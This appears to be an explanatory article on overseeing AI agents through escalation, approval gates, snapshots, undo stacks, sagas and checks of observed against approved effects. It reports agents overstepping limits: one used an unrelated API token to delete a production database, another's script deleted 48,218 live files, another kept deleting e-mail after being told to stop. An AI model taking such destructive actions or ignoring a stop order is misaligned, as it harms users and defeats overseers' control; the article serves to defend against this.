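# Human oversight of AI agents through escalation records and rollback: when automatic remediation should replace a person

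## What happens when an agent's action goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on other systems through tools. It can run commands on a computer, change database records, send e-mail or delete cloud storage. Human oversight of an agent means that a person can see what it has done or is about to do, stop it, and order a repair if something breaks. Engineers have long overseen ordinary scripts this way, but agents are harder to oversee because they choose their own steps toward a goal, and the person who set the goal may learn of a step only after it has happened.

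### Two deletions

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an API token (a key that lets a program send commands to the provider), found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single delete command. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, held both the live production database that customers depend on and its backups.

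Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was at his computer and watched it happen, then got texts because systems were going down. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive. More than thirty hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, so he restored a three-month-old backup. By then it was Saturday, renters were turning up to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

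Railway's own account supports the core of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed for the company that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API ran the command as it would have run one from any script. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers; Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though he conceded that the easiest way to create a token produced a broad one. Crane thought the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made them look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups off site. The nine-second figure comes only from Crane's account. The agent's reason for acting is even less certain. When Crane asked it to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only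 staging. A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command, so the agent's explanation is poor evidence of cause.

The other incident, from September 2026, is less well supported because all the evidence comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The developer had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten of the jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a test copy of the project. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. The agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror, and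 the script followed the junctions to the live files.

It deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the mirror and were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the deletion took 103 seconds. The script had a safeguard, but the reports differ on why it failed. According to TechRadar, it protected the junction folders themselves but nothing nested below them, while Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reported that it guarded against symbolic links, a related kind of pointer, but not junctions. The script also deleted data from the local store of Git, the program that keeps a project's earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer produce their contents. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub or a similar service, which would have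 held a copy elsewhere.

### From act to repair

In both cases the agent acted through a *tool call*, a request that the agent writes and another program executes, such as "run this script" or "delete this volume". An *effect* is a lasting change that the action makes to a system or to the world. The size of the effects depends little on the number of calls. PocketOS lost its database to a single call, and one cleanup script made all 55,550 deletions in the other case. Effects also spread beyond the system on which the agent acts. Friday's command indirectly left a renter at a counter on Saturday morning without a booking.

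Detection comes next, when someone or something notices that the action's effects differ from the intended ones. This difference is the *deviation*; in the mirror case, it is the 48,218 live files. Crane could see the deletion, and an outage soon confirmed it. The Claude Code developer heard from the agent itself, which posted a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The message was accurate and prompt, but the script had already run. Relying on such reports would be unwise, because an agent that has misunderstood the state of a system may also report it wrongly.

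Somebody then has to decide what to do. *Escalation* means handing a decision from an automated system to a person. The *reviewer* is the person who receives the decision and has the authority to make it. Neither agent escalated before it acted. The message to Craig has the form of an escalation, but by then the developer had almost no options left.

*Remediation* is the general term for any response to a deviation. *Containment* stops further effects without undoing those that have occurred, for instance by pausing the agent or cancelling its token. *Rollback* restores the state that existed before the action. Railway's recovery of the database was a slow rollback, whereas the three-month-old backup restored a much earlier state that lacked the latest bookings. *Compensation* is a new action that offsets an effect that can't be undone, such as a refund to a customer whose car was not there.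 Crane's reconstruction of bookings from other sources on the Saturday was *repair*.

Containing a misbehaving agent is often difficult. In late February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after it had behaved well on a small test inbox. TechRadar reports that it began to delete and archive hundreds of messages and kept going when she told it to stop. An instruction to stop is just another input to the system that is misbehaving, so reliable containment has to work from outside, by cutting off the process or its access.

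Rollback can fail when an action also destroys the data needed to undo it, and both deletions exposed this weakness. PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the deleted volume, and the developer's Git history was in the folder tree that the script was clearing. Claude Code has a built-in undo, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, citing Anthropic's documentation, notes that it tracks changes the agent makes with its own editing tools and does not cover files that a shell command deletes. Some actions are also much harder to reverse than others, even with preparation.

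### Before the act or after it

A person can review an agent's action before or after it runs. Reviewing it beforehand requires an *approval gate*, a check that holds the action until a person or a program allows it. Railway's product has such a gate, which Abdelwahab describes as staged changes. Changes to a project collect in a list, the user reviews the differences, and none of the changes takes effect until the user deploys them. Review afterwards is useful only if there is a way to undo the action. Railway's dashboard allowed this for volume deletion by waiting 48 hours between the request and the erasure. The agent used Railway's API, which had neither protection for volume deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

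Blocking an action and repairing its result fail in different ways. A successful block leaves nothing to clean up, but blocking makes every action wait, including the great majority that would have been harmless. It also depends on how well the reviewer can foresee an action's effects from the request. If the developer in the Claude Code case had been asked to approve the cleanup script, the request would have been to delete an old test copy, which was exactly what the job required. Somebody who read the code closely and knew about the 614 junctions might have refused, but most people would probably have approved it. A count of deleted files afterward would have shown the error at once, since over 55,000 were deleted when about 7,300 were expected.

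PocketOS is a better case for the gate, because deleting a whole storage volume is obviously alarming and the agent's task did not call for it. But a reviewer would still have needed to recognize that the volume served production, and the command did not make this clear because it identified the volume by a string of letters and digits.

Repairing an action afterwards lets work proceed at full speed, and the person judging it can look at what happened instead of guessing. But somebody has to notice the problem in time, the rollback has to work, and it can't undo effects that have already reached other people. Crane reacted quickly to the deletion of his database in April, but this helped him very little because Railway's 48-hour delay didn't cover the API. If it had, he could presumably have had the database back within minutes of seeing the deletion.

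### Consent, veto and report

Engineers were asking how much a machine should do without a person long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and proposed a ten-level scale for dividing the work between operator and computer. Later writers mostly cite the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At levels two to four, it offers options, narrows them down or recommends one, and the person does the rest. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the person.

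Three levels in the middle matter most for the oversight of agents:

- At level five the computer carries out its proposal only if the person approves. This is automation by consent.
- At level six it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. This is automation subject to veto.
- At level seven it acts and then has to inform the person. (At level eight it informs the person only on request.)

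Consent, veto and act-and-report can look much alike when the reviewer is attentive, but they differ when the reviewer is asleep, in a meeting or busy with forty other alerts. Under consent, the agent does nothing until the reviewer approves. Under veto, the action proceeds unless the reviewer objects, so the reviewer's control depends mostly on the length of the veto window. If the window is shorter than the time a person needs to notice and understand the request, the agent effectively has permission to act. Under act-and-report, the agent acts whether or not the reviewer responds, and the reviewer can only repair the result.

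The level that somebody intends can also differ from the level that a system enforces. Crane's agent had instructions not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and he took the deletion to be a breach of those rules. The instructions set up something like a consent requirement, but nothing between the agent and the storage enforced it, and the agent explained itself only when Crane asked, so the actual arrangement was at about level eight. Crane concluded that a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives as text) is advice, and that enforcement has to sit in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions. He had an obvious interest in placing the blame there, but his argument holds regardless, because a rule that an agent can break by mistake does not protect anyone from the agent's mistakes.

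Parasuraman and colleagues refined the scale by applying it separately to four functions that a machine might take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level, so a single rating of an agent's autonomy is too coarse. A company could fully automate detection but require consent for every rollback, or let a program pause an agent on its own authority while a person decides about refunds. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A person who used to delete volumes and now approves deletions has a different job and may not be good at it.

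### A late answer or a wrong repair

The case for letting programs respond by themselves is mostly that they are faster than people. The cleanup script removed about 470 live files a second on average. If the rate was steady, a reviewer who reacted in thirty seconds, which is fast for someone who has to read and understand a message, would have saved about 34,000 files and lost 14,000. In nine seconds even a diligent person can do hardly anything, and a reviewer who does answer in time may still approve the wrong thing.

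Yet PocketOS can also be read as a warning against automatic repair, because the agent made the deletion to fix a fault and did so without asking anybody. Abdelwahab argued that this is typical of agents, which tend to carry on after a mistake and can make matters worse as they try to correct it, whereas a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help. He gave no figures, and many engineers have also made a problem worse while trying to fix it. In May 2026 a Railway customer, siriuswitje (2026), made a similar complaint in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, reporting that Railway's AI agent had responded to trouble with a database by attaching a new, empty volume in place of the one that held the data. The report is unverified but plausible, because a service with an empty volume may start without errors, and a program that checks only whether the service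 is running would count that as a success.

Somebody has to answer for a repair that goes wrong, but the two deletions give little assurance that anyone will. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Railway changed its API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered. In the Claude Code case, most commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for having no remote copy. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, told Aquino that when one agent's work crosses several departments, a company has to settle which one owns the consequences. A reviewer who approves a rollback that destroys good data made the decision and can explain it, but nobody is in that position when a repair starts automatically, unless somebody accepted responsibility before it ran.

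## Sort actions by whether they can be undone, and prepare the rollback

Whether an agent may act first and report afterwards depends largely on whether someone can undo its changes. Permission alone isn't enough. Railway's API accepted the token that deleted PocketOS's database, but the token carried no information about how much damage a deletion would do or who could reverse it. A designer therefore has to sort an agent's actions by how well someone can undo them, preferably before giving the agent its tools.

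### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale with five classes:

| Class | What somebody can recover | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A state the owner accepts as equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Creating a database table, which a later command can remove | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
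| R3, hard to recover | Something, but only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would recall or offset the effect | Sending a message to someone outside the organisation | Never act alone |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent carries out R1 actions and then reports them, but it normally needs a person's consent for R2 and R3 actions. An operator can still explicitly authorise an R4 action.

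Waghmare and Sufi classify each call together with its arguments, assuming that it does what the caller asked. If a call has several effects, the least recoverable one determines its class. A tool that nobody has rated counts as R4. They also warn that a database command starting with SELECT, the keyword for reading, may call a function that writes. Messages are rated strictly because deleting one from the server does not make its readers forget it. But when an action merely triggers a notification, as moving a calendar entry might, the class depends on whether somebody can undo the action. This convention is debatable, and Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

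An agent can make R1 changes without asking, so the definition of R1 matters most. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first condition, showing what a record used to contain without giving anyone the means to restore it.

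PocketOS met the first condition because Railway kept disaster backups off site. It failed the second because neither Crane nor the agent could restore them, and recovery had to wait for Railway's staff. That makes the deletion R3 at best. By Saturday, when renters were at the counter, PocketOS had failed the third condition too. If the 48-hour delay had covered the API, the same command would have been close to R1. In the mirror case, nobody had saved a separate copy of the live files, so deleting them was R4 unless another way to recover them turned up. That deletion also shows a limit of sorting actions by tool. The agent's call simply ran a script, and the script's effects depended on 614 junctions that were not in the call. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their classifier can rate arbitrary scripts.

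### How far to trust the labels

To try the scale, Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call tools. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are R4, the class that should never run unattended. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and each describes the broadest thing a tool can do. They don't measure how often a deployed agent does something irreversible.

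MCP already lets a toolmaker attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads or that it may destroy data. Using these hints instead of the registry would change the class of many tools. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 tools and translated them into classes, which differed from their own labels for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a stricter class in 85 cases and a laxer one in 33. No combination of hints can express "compensable", so the classes necessarily differed for every comparable R2 tool. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for approval. In 20 of those cases, the hints would have let through a call that needed approval under the registry. Ten of the tools labelled R4 carried a read-only hint. Because the registry is itself a draft, these figures count disagreements and don't establish whether the hints or the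 registry were right.

A human review gives some idea of how reliable the draft is. Sufi rated a sample of 150 tools, declining to rate two for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were higher than the registry's and six were lower. The review was hardly independent, because Sufi was a co-author and, for 139 of the ratings, approved batches of proposals from an AI system, some of which contained errors. Waghmare and Sufi therefore decline to treat the figure as an accuracy rate. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, where disagreement is likely to be highest, so it probably understates agreement across the whole registry.

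The breakdown is more worrying than the average. The reviewer agreed with 28 of 34 labels at R0 and 30 of 34 at R4, but with only one of 31 at R1. He moved 15 of the R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4, partly because he made different assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it. The suggested policy would let an agent use R1 tools without asking. A company that adopts somebody else's labels should probably start by checking the R1 entries against its own backups and permissions, because whether an R1 label is correct depends on those as much as on the tool.

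### Snapshots

A *snapshot* is a copy of some state, taken before an action. To roll back, a program overwrites the current state with the copy. The program must save the state, confirm that the save succeeded, and only then let the agent act. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a confirmed snapshot can lower an action to R1, but if the save fails, the action goes back to its original class. When they made the save unavailable in a test, the system withheld the edit every time.

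A snapshot lets people undo an action without understanding what it did. A snapshot of the developer's disk taken before the cleanup script ran would have restored all 48,218 live files, even if nobody had thought about junctions. But a snapshot restores only what somebody copied. Restoring a file doesn't recall an e-mail that the agent sent with the file attached. Sometimes few actions qualify, too. Waghmare and Sufi judged that 15 of 59 recorded actions that appended text to a file met their conditions for a private snapshot. Snapshots restored all 15 files exactly in a simulation that assumed working storage and sufficient permissions.

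Several research systems try to reduce the overhead of snapshots so that an agent's whole working environment can be saved often. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists three: CRAB, which bases how much it saves on the effects visible to the operating system; DeltaBox, which quickly rolls back files and running processes; and AgentRewind, which saves the agent's context together with its environment.

### Undo stacks

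An *undo stack* stores inverse actions instead of copies. Each time the agent does something, a program adds the action that would reverse it to the top of the stack, and a rollback works from the top down. If an agent creates a folder, moves a report into it and then renames the report, the rollback restores the old name, moves the report out and deletes the folder. Deleting the folder first would delete the report as well. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs cloud services, as working this way, with a dedicated undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and reverts a batch that has made matters worse.

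In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) work out how far back a rollback should go in a related case, in which a user changes the instructions while the agent is already at work. They sort actions much as Waghmare and Sufi do, into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation, and those that are irreversible. Going further back never reduces the compensation required or the amount of completed work thrown away, but not going back far enough leaves a conflicting action in place. The best stopping point is therefore just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. If step 7 of 12 is the first such action, the agent keeps steps 1 to 6.

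In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this rule gave results about as good as starting from scratch, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. But the published algorithm reverses the later actions from the earliest to the latest, which would delete the report in the folder example. The rule also can't help with an irreversible conflict. Zhai and colleagues prove, almost directly from their definitions, that no planner can fully satisfy the new instructions in that case. A better model would not change this, but changing the tool might, for example by adding a cancellation command to a booking service.

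### Sagas

Databases have a strong form of undo called a transaction, which makes a group of changes succeed or fail together. Transactions work badly for long jobs, because other users may have to wait or may build on changes that later disappear. They are also rarely available across companies. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each one with a compensating step that offsets it. If a transaction fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order.

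Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, adapt this to agents, with the example of a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a car. The agent books the flight and the hotel, and then the car booking fails. Their system proceeds as follows:

1. Before each tool call, a program outside the agent writes the call to a log as pending. When the call returns, it adds the result and marks the call as completed.
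2. When a call fails, the program first retries it if the fault looks temporary, and then asks a language model for an alternative, such as another car firm.
3. If neither works, the program reads the log and puts the completed calls in reverse order, so that it cancels the hotel before the flight.
4. For each call it looks up the compensating tool and finds the inputs that tool needs. Cancelling the flight takes the confirmation reference from the original booking.
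5. It runs the compensations and gives the agent a summary, so that the agent does not go on to charge for a trip that no longer exists.

Because the log records what happened, nobody has to predict the agent's steps. This suits agents, which choose their steps as they go, better than recovery code written in advance for a fixed sequence. Overlapping calls can still cause ordering problems, so the runtime in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) waits for each external call to finish before it issues the next, which makes it slower.

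Sagas depend on pairing each tool with the right compensating tool. Perera and colleagues make the dangerous assumption that if their system can't find a compensating tool, the original tool has no side effects. They call this a simplification that may need further work. Under the RAC rule, an unlisted tool that sends e-mail counts as harmless, so a rollback could finish without anyone learning that a message had not been retracted. Waghmare and Sufi default the other way, to R4. In RAC, the toolmaker or the developer can supply the pairs. If neither does, the system asks a language model to find them, which brings back some of the guesswork that the log was meant to remove.

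A compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. In Perera and colleagues' published algorithm, the first failed compensation ends the rollback and sends the user an error. If the hotel accepts its cancellation and the airline refuses, the customer has a flight but no hotel room. Somebody then has to decide whether to rebook the hotel or keep arguing with the airline, and a program that keeps retrying the cancellation would be little help.

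One can look for the way back before acting. Kang and colleagues had a human curator write down which tools reverse which others and how reliably. Their system searches these entries for a sequence that would undo a proposed call, scores each step between 0 and 1, and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step:

score = min(step₁, step₂, …, stepₙ)

An exact inverse in which the curator has full confidence scores 1. A compensation loses a share for what it fails to recover, so a cancellation with a fee that the curator weighs at 0.3 would score 0.7. An irreversible step scores 0, and so does any sequence that contains one. Kang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.80, so the 0.7 call would not run. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, applying this threshold improved the agents' average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain, and stronger agents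 often did worse. The reversibility score doesn't account for whether the customer wanted the irreversible action, and people often do want to buy a non-refundable ticket. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the refusals did more good than harm.

### Staging before commit

The remaining approach is to keep changes provisional until a person or a system commits them. The agent works on a copy, a draft or an open transaction, which is easy to discard because nobody else has used it. Railway's staged changes work this way, and so in effect does its 48-hour delay, which treats a deletion as only a request at first. The pause before commit is also a good time to compare the planned effects with the staged ones.

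Staging fails if a tool commits on its own. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that writes to SQLite, a common database program whose ROLLBACK command abandons an open transaction. The tool committed each update before it returned, so no transaction was open when they issued ROLLBACK. Knowing that a database supports rollback is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent's updates can be rolled back.

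Staging is also awkward when the next step depends on a real response. An agent can't plan a transfer around a hotel booking it has staged but not made. The longer a change stays staged, the more the live version may change in the meantime. *Safe to Resume?* names Atomix and Cordon as systems that address how to safely commit effects outside the agent's own environment, where the hard cases are.

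### The agent's memory and the state of the world

Rolling back an agent can mean restoring its epistemic state or restoring the state of the world. Zhai and colleagues, who draw this distinction, define the epistemic state as the agent's context, beliefs and gathered information. A program can always restore an earlier version of this state because it is data, but whether the world can be restored depends on what the agent did. If an agent sends an invoice and somebody then restores its memory from five minutes before, the invoice is still in the customer's inbox, but the agent's memory no longer includes sending it.

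An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat an action it has already completed. *ACRFence* (2026) tested a coding agent with a built-in restore function. The agent repeated a completed action in every trial with a restoration and in none of the trials without one. An ordinary program that resumes from a saved point tends to send an identical request, which a server can detect as a duplicate. A language model is likely to write a slightly different request with a new reference number, so the server processes it as a new one.

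The remedy is to keep the log of external effects somewhere that a restoration doesn't touch, and to check it before the agent repeats anything. The reverse mistake is to restore the files but not the agent's memory, in which case the agent may carry on as though its edits were still there. The summary in the last step of Perera and colleagues' procedure matters because the agent has to learn what somebody else has undone.

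### When a colleague has edited the file since

Restoring a snapshot returns a file to its earlier state, which is the right result only if nobody has made useful changes since. Suppose an agent makes a wrong edit at ten, a colleague adds a paragraph at eleven, and somebody notices the agent's mistake at noon. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both the mistake and the colleague's paragraph. The usual test only compares the restored file with the saved copy, so the rollback would pass despite the lost paragraph.

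Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of handling this. The first restores the whole file unconditionally. The second restores it only if it is still exactly as the agent left it. The third is a *three-way merge*, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

| Since the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
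|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague has edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague has edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left as it is | File left as it is |

Each result was the same for all four test files, which differed only in character set and line endings. The tests were small, and the edits were made strictly one after another, so they don't show what happens when a colleague is typing while the rollback runs. A merge can also succeed technically but produce nonsense, for instance if the colleague's new paragraph discusses a figure that the agent had inserted. Still, the tests are strong evidence against unconditionally restoring anything that other people can edit. When a guarded method leaves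 the file as it is, the agent's mistake remains until a person fixes it, which is slower than restoring the whole file but doesn't discard anyone's edits.

Git has a similar difficulty. A *commit* in Git is a saved version of a project, and a common way to undo the latest one is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back by one commit without changing the files. When the agent's commit was the latest, a soft reset restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the reset removed that person's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file survived on disk. A check that the latest commit was still the agent's stopped the reset and kept the later work.

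Waghmare and Sufi also found a failure that involved no second person. If the agent committed in the middle of a merge (the joining of two lines of work), the soft reset restored the files but not the markers that record a merge in progress. They had rated the commit tool R1 because of that reset, so their own test showed that the rating does not hold in every case. A similar problem appeared when a user had staged one version of a file for the next commit and then kept editing. After the agent cleared the staging area, adding the file again staged the newer text, and the version the user had chosen was no longer in the staging area.

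In SQLite, dropping a table that the agent had just created restored the database to its former state, except that tables with automatic numbering left a small internal table behind. If somebody had added a row to the new table before the drop, that row was lost, and the database again looked exactly as it had at the start. For changed values, a conditional reversal worked better. It restored the old value only where the current value was still the one the agent had written. This corrected the agent's row while preserving a later edit to another row. If somebody had since changed the same row, the command matched nothing and left the newer value in place.

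A rollback that runs seconds after an action will seldom conflict with later changes, but one that waits overnight for a reviewer often will. When Railway recovered PocketOS's database three days after its deletion, PocketOS had already restored an old backup and its customers had been rebuilding bookings by hand. Replacing the live database with the recovered one would have erased whatever they had entered over the weekend. Any rollback test should therefore check separately that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's work is still there.

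### Backups within the agent's reach

The second condition for exact restoration is that the actor must be able to write the old state back. But an actor that can write to both the live data and the copies can destroy both. This happened to PocketOS's ordinary backups and to the Git history in the mirror case, although a list of safeguards would have included a backup in each case.

The permission should be split between two credentials. The agent's credential can add a snapshot and request a restoration, but deleting or overwriting snapshots requires a second credential that the agent never holds. The second credential must not be stored on the same machine, given how Crane's agent got its token. Restoration requests also need some limit, because a restoration overwrites live data and can do as much damage as the mistake it is meant to correct.

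Waghmare and Sufi leave most of this to whoever deploys the agent. Their classifier checks that somebody has declared what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and that a snapshot exists before the action runs. It does not make the backup or test that it works. The retention period deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a copy that expires after a day can't undo a mistake discovered at the end of the month. An untested copy may be incomplete or, like Railway's, may need the provider's staff to restore it. Before an action gets an R1 rating that depends on a backup, somebody ought to have rehearsed the restore successfully, with the permissions that will be available when it is needed.

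### Effects spread over several systems

A single job often touches several services, and none of them can restore the others. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, while a settled flight booking must stay as it is. The paper's prototype, TaskVM, operates such applications through their ordinary screens. When the user asks for a rollback, it previews which steps it would reverse and marks the effects it can't offset. If a colleague has made an edit in the meantime, TaskVM shows it as a conflict for the user to resolve. TaskVM doesn't control the applications, so it can't guarantee that either all of them roll back or none do. It succeeded in four of the six trials that called for a restoration. Two comparison agents succeeded in none of three and none of five,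 but neither had a restore command, so the comparison shows little beyond the value of having one.

It may not be clear what there is to undo. A remote service may carry out a request and still return an error because something went wrong on the way back, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* warns against treating such an error as proof that nothing happened. After an error from a flight-booking service, retrying might book a second flight, while moving on as though the request had failed would leave any first booking in place. Before compensating, the program has to check which bookings the service has on record.

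Rollback is also harder when one agent hands work to another, perhaps at a different company. The second agent can't see the first agent's plan, so it can't use a compensating action recorded only there. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes writing the compensating action into the capability token, the credential that authorises the second agent to act, so that the agent receives the means of undoing an action along with permission to take it. The paper itself calls this claim highly contestable. One difficulty is that a credential may expire before a mistake surfaces. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) identifies rollback after the original authority has lapsed as an open problem and reports finding no benchmark that tests it.

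Rollback is also rare in the research Ding and colleagues surveyed. Of the 435 works they coded on agents that keep state between sessions, 27 (about 6%) offered any kind of rollback. That total combines three operations: reverting a stored fact or other internal state, compensating a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. They consider the last kind even rarer. None of the coded works reported how often recovery succeeded after state had gone wrong, or what resources it took. The survey covers research concerned mainly with memory, so it doesn't show how many commercial products offer rollback. Even in that research, interest in rollback is recent. The share of works offering it was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026.

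Rollback of external effects is rare because it depends on more than the agent's developer. The developer alone can make the copy needed to revert internal state, but undoing an external effect requires the other party to offer a way back, and a record linking the effect to the action that caused it. Ding and colleagues stress that this record must exist from the moment of the action, so it can't be added after trouble starts. *Agent libOS* (2026) compares earlier systems and finds that a local transaction or replay log is insufficient by itself, and that every guarantee about external effects rests on a specific arrangement, such as a compensating transaction or a record that lets the receiver recognise duplicates. Existing permission software doesn't help much either. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that it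 answers requests with allow or deny and cannot express an order to roll back a committed effect.

Some effects can't be compensated for, however well the designer prepares. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes a user who has lost a deposit that no later action can return, and argues that for such a step the system owes the user a decision because it can't offer a rollback. The paper also predicts that making the reversible parts of a job very easy to undo will change how agents and people treat the irreversible parts. Someone who has undone twenty small edits with a click, for example, may then approve a payment with just as little thought.

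## Compare expected effects with observed effects

A rollback can start only after a person or an automated check detects that an action went wrong. The easiest signal to get is the reply from the system that carried out the action, but "success" usually means only that the system did what was requested. The reply doesn't list everything that changed as a result, or show whether the person who approved the request would have approved those changes.

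*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a program that stands between an agent and the systems it changes. Before an action runs, the application that owns the task gives EffectMatch a list of the changes it has approved. EffectMatch then collects the changes the action makes and compares them with the list.

### Invoice 4711

In the paper's running example, an agent is processing invoice 4711. The application has approved one change, from "pending" to "paid" in the invoice's status. The agent writes a database command that does this, the agent has permission to run it, and the database reports success. Three things can still go wrong:

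- Somebody may block the vendor after the approval and before the command runs, which leaves the approval out of date.
- The database may contain a *trigger*, a stored rule that runs automatically when certain data change. Here it adds a notification that nobody approved.
- If the agent also sends a payment through a remote service, the reply may get lost, so that nobody knows whether the money went out.

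The trigger is the hardest of these to spot. The command's text is the same whether or not the trigger exists, so checking the request can't reveal it. Reading the invoice back doesn't help either, because the invoice is correctly marked as paid.

Zhang and colleagues measured this limit with 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, though one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. They asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approve or withhold each action. Because the visible evidence was the same, each answer applied to both cases in a pair. The model approved eight pairs and withheld 30, so it stopped 30 faulty actions but also 30 correct ones. A human reviewer with the same information would face the same trade-off, since letting *x* of the correct actions run means stopping at most 38 − *x* of the faulty ones. Comparing expected and observed effects after execution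 distinguished the faulty action from the correct one in all 38 pairs.

EffectMatch handles the invoice as follows:

1. The application fixes the approved change, which includes no new notification. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution, so that nobody can reuse it later.
2. EffectMatch examines the database's live configuration for every route by which the command could cause a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each route. If it finds one that it can neither observe nor block, it refuses to start.
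3. It runs the command inside an open transaction, so the changes are still provisional. The trigger fires inside the same transaction. EffectMatch also forces any checks that the database would normally postpone until commit to run now, in case they set off further changes.
4. Audit records in the transaction show an update to the invoice and an insertion into the notifications table.
5. EffectMatch compares these with the approved change and finds the insertion left over.
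6. It rolls back the transaction. The invoice is still pending and the notifications table is still empty.
7. It saves the rejection where later programs will look for it, so that none of them starts reconciling the accounts as though the invoice had been paid.

This is staging with a comparison just before the commit. The comparison can't show that the notification was harmful. Sending it may well have been the company's normal practice, in which case the approved list was incomplete and somebody should correct it.

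### Approved outcome, execution outcome and boundary

The *approved outcome*, A, is the precise form of the expected effects. Zhang and colleagues define it as the finite multiset of lasting changes that the approving party accepts for this execution. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repetition does, so two identical notifications count as two changes. For the invoice:

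A = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid }

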